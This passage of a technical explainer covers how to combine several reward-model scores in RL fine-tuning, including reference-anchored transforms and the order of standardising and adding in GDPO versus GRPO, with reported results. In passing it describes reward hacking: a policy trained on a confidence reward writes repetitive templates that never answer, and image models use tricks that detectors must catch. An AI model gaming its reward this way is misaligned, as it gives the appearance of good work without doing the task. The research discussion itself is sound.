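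The subtraction has to come before the sigmoid. If the reward model adds 100 to every score for this prompt, the reference's score rises too, and the last column stays the same. Without the subtraction, the log sigmoids of 99, 103 and 105 would all be practically zero, so they would not steer the policy toward any one of the three answers.

The transformation also limits length bias, but only partly. If padding raises an answer's score by half a point, the transformed reward rises by only 0.02 when the answer was already 3 points above the reference, but by 0.47, almost the full half point, when it was 3 points below.

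Wang and colleagues combine several qualities by adding the transformed scores. If judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good in both respects. In their example, one answer beats the reference with 90% probability on each quality, and another does so with 45% probability on one quality and 99% on the other. The raw Bradley-Terry scores add up to the same total for both answers, 4.4 points above the references. The transformed sum favours the first answer because it has an 81% probability of being good in both respects, compared with 45% for the second.

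The researchers trained policies with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using a range of KL penalties. With raw scores, the policies usually did poorly on one of the two qualities. The transformed scores led to better combined results on the two at every distance from the starting model.

The result depends on the choice of reference. For harmlessness, the researchers used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores. A score of zero therefore means that an answer is as harmless as a refusal on one scale and more helpful than most of the starting model's answers on the other. Raising the helpfulness reference would put more answers below it and give helpfulness more influence.

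The transformation doesn't correct for differences in score scale either. An answer two points below the reference gets −2.13, but on a reward model with twice the scale, the same answer would be four points below and get −4.02. The sum has the intended meaning only if both models predict their judges' choices accurately.

### Standardising before or after adding

Another way to put rewards on a common scale is to standardise them within a group of answers, as GRPO does. Many developers add the rewards first and standardise the sum. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) introduces group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, which first standardises each reward within the group, then adds the results and standardises the sums over the whole batch.

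The table compares the two orders for four answers and two rewards. The first reward's spread is ten times as wide as the second's. The last column omits the batch step, which doesn't change the ranking of the answers.

| Answer | First reward | Second reward | Added, then standardised | Standardised, then added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.09 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
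| 4 | 0 | 0 | −1.09 | −2 |

Answers 2 and 3 each succeed on one reward and fail on the other. If we add the rewards before standardising, training encourages answer 3 and discourages answer 2, and the second reward has almost no effect. If we standardise each reward before adding, the two answers get equal scores.

The reason is simple algebra. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards within the group, $s$ the standard deviation of their sum, and $z_1$ and $z_2$ an answer's standardised rewards. Standardising the sum gives

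$$\frac{s_1 z_1 + s_2 z_2}{s},$$

so each reward counts in proportion to its spread, whatever importance the developer meant it to have. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, gives the same reason for standardising first. Leaving out the division by $s$, as Dr. GRPO does, doesn't solve the problem, because the ratio of the two weights stays the same. In a test on calling software tools, a small Qwen model trained that way never learned the required format. It used the correct format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 81% with GDPO.

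Liu and colleagues also trained three models on mathematics with two rewards: one point for a correct result and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows their accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition with 30 difficult problems, and the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
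| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures here. On the four other benchmarks, GDPO always kept more answers within the limit, but it made the two larger models no more accurate overall than GRPO did. In the eight accuracy comparisons for those two models, GRPO was ahead in four and GDPO in three.

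The rewards for correctness and length are both either 0 or 1, so their standard deviations depend on how often the answers succeed. If 15 of 16 answers stay within the length limit and 8 are correct, the standard deviation is 0.24 for length and 0.5 for correctness. Standardising each reward separately then roughly doubles the weight of length relative to correctness, which may explain the better control of length.

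The length reward lowered accuracy on AIME with either order. Giving the point for length only to correct answers worked better. The 7B model trained with GDPO then reached 57.7% accuracy, higher than before training, and 12.3% of its answers exceeded the length limit.

### A test of the order alone

In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) compared standardising two rewards before adding them with adding them first, and kept everything else the same. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems without using the solutions. One reward was the share of seven sampled answers that reached the same result, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The other, which had a much wider spread, was the model's confidence in its own tokens.

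| | Standardised, then added | Added, then standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy on GSM8K | 73.0% | 69.4% |
| Accuracy after 280 steps | 67.2% | 46.5% |

When the researchers added the two rewards before standardising, the confidence reward's gradient was 10 to 20 times as large as the agreement reward's. Standardising each reward first made the gradients similar in size. The confidence reward was also more dangerous to optimise. A model trained on it alone ended up writing templates of about 100 tokens that never reached an answer, because repeating a fixed phrase makes every token easy to predict.

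The experiment shows that the order of standardising and adding can matter, but not that standardising first is always better. In this case, the reward with the wider spread was the worse guide. If it had been the better one, adding first might have produced the better policy. Both rewards also came from the policy itself rather than from learned reward models.

Image generation provides some evidence with a Bradley-Terry reward. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with two rewards, the human-preference reward model PickScore and a checklist of whether the image contains what the prompt asked for. Training on PickScore alone lowered the checklist score by 1.1%, and training on the checklist alone lowered PickScore by 2.5%. Training on both with GDPO raised the checklist score by 10.5% and PickScore by 3.5%. This comparison shows the benefit of using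 both rewards, but doesn't isolate the effect of the order.

A later image-generation recipe shows how offsets can return. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) standardise each reward over a batch of many prompts. If a detector finds a known trick in an image, such as garbled text that nobody requested, they set a positive preference reward to zero and leave a negative one unchanged.

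The prompt offset can affect whether a reward is positive. Suppose one prompt's images have standardised preference rewards between 1 and 2, and another's between −2 and −1. For the first prompt, an image that uses the trick and scores 2 drops to 0, below all the others. For the second, an image that uses the trick and scores −1 keeps that score and remains the best. Standardising within each prompt's group would avoid this. Even so, the rule achieved a 63.5% win rate over the original model, compared with 52.6% for adding the detector's result as another reward, though each figure comes from a single training run.

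### What a common zero and spread leave unsettled

Standardising each reward model's scores separately within a prompt's group of answers gives them an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Pair centring and reference answers provide only a common zero. None of these methods can make reward models agree. If one model gives two answers standardised scores of 1 and −1 and the other gives −1 and 1, each answer's total is zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair. A developer has to decide which model to trust more, and needs information beyond the scores to do so.

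The methods don't give the models a common unit of quality either. A standardised score of 1 means one standard deviation above the group's average, and the difference in quality this represents depends on the group. It may separate a correct proof from a wrong one if the group's eight answers are very different, but reflect only the placement of a comma if they are nearly identical.

Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation can enlarge differences that are only noise. Suppose one model's scores for two answers differ by 0.01, which implies a 50.2% chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, and another's differ by 5, which implies a 99.3% chance. If the group contains only these two answers, both gaps become 2 after standardising, so a near-tie counts as much as a nearly certain preference. Developers usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to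 avoid dividing by zero, but this reduces the problem only if the constant is large compared with the noise.

Standardising scores separately for each prompt can enlarge a length bias. When all of a policy's answers to an easy question are equally good, most of the difference in their scores may come from length. Standardising gives that difference the same spread as a real difference in quality on a harder question. A developer can reduce the problem by subtracting each prompt's average and then dividing by a standard deviation computed over many prompts. This removes the offsets between prompts and keeps small differences small, but a reward model that favours long answers on every prompt will still favour them.
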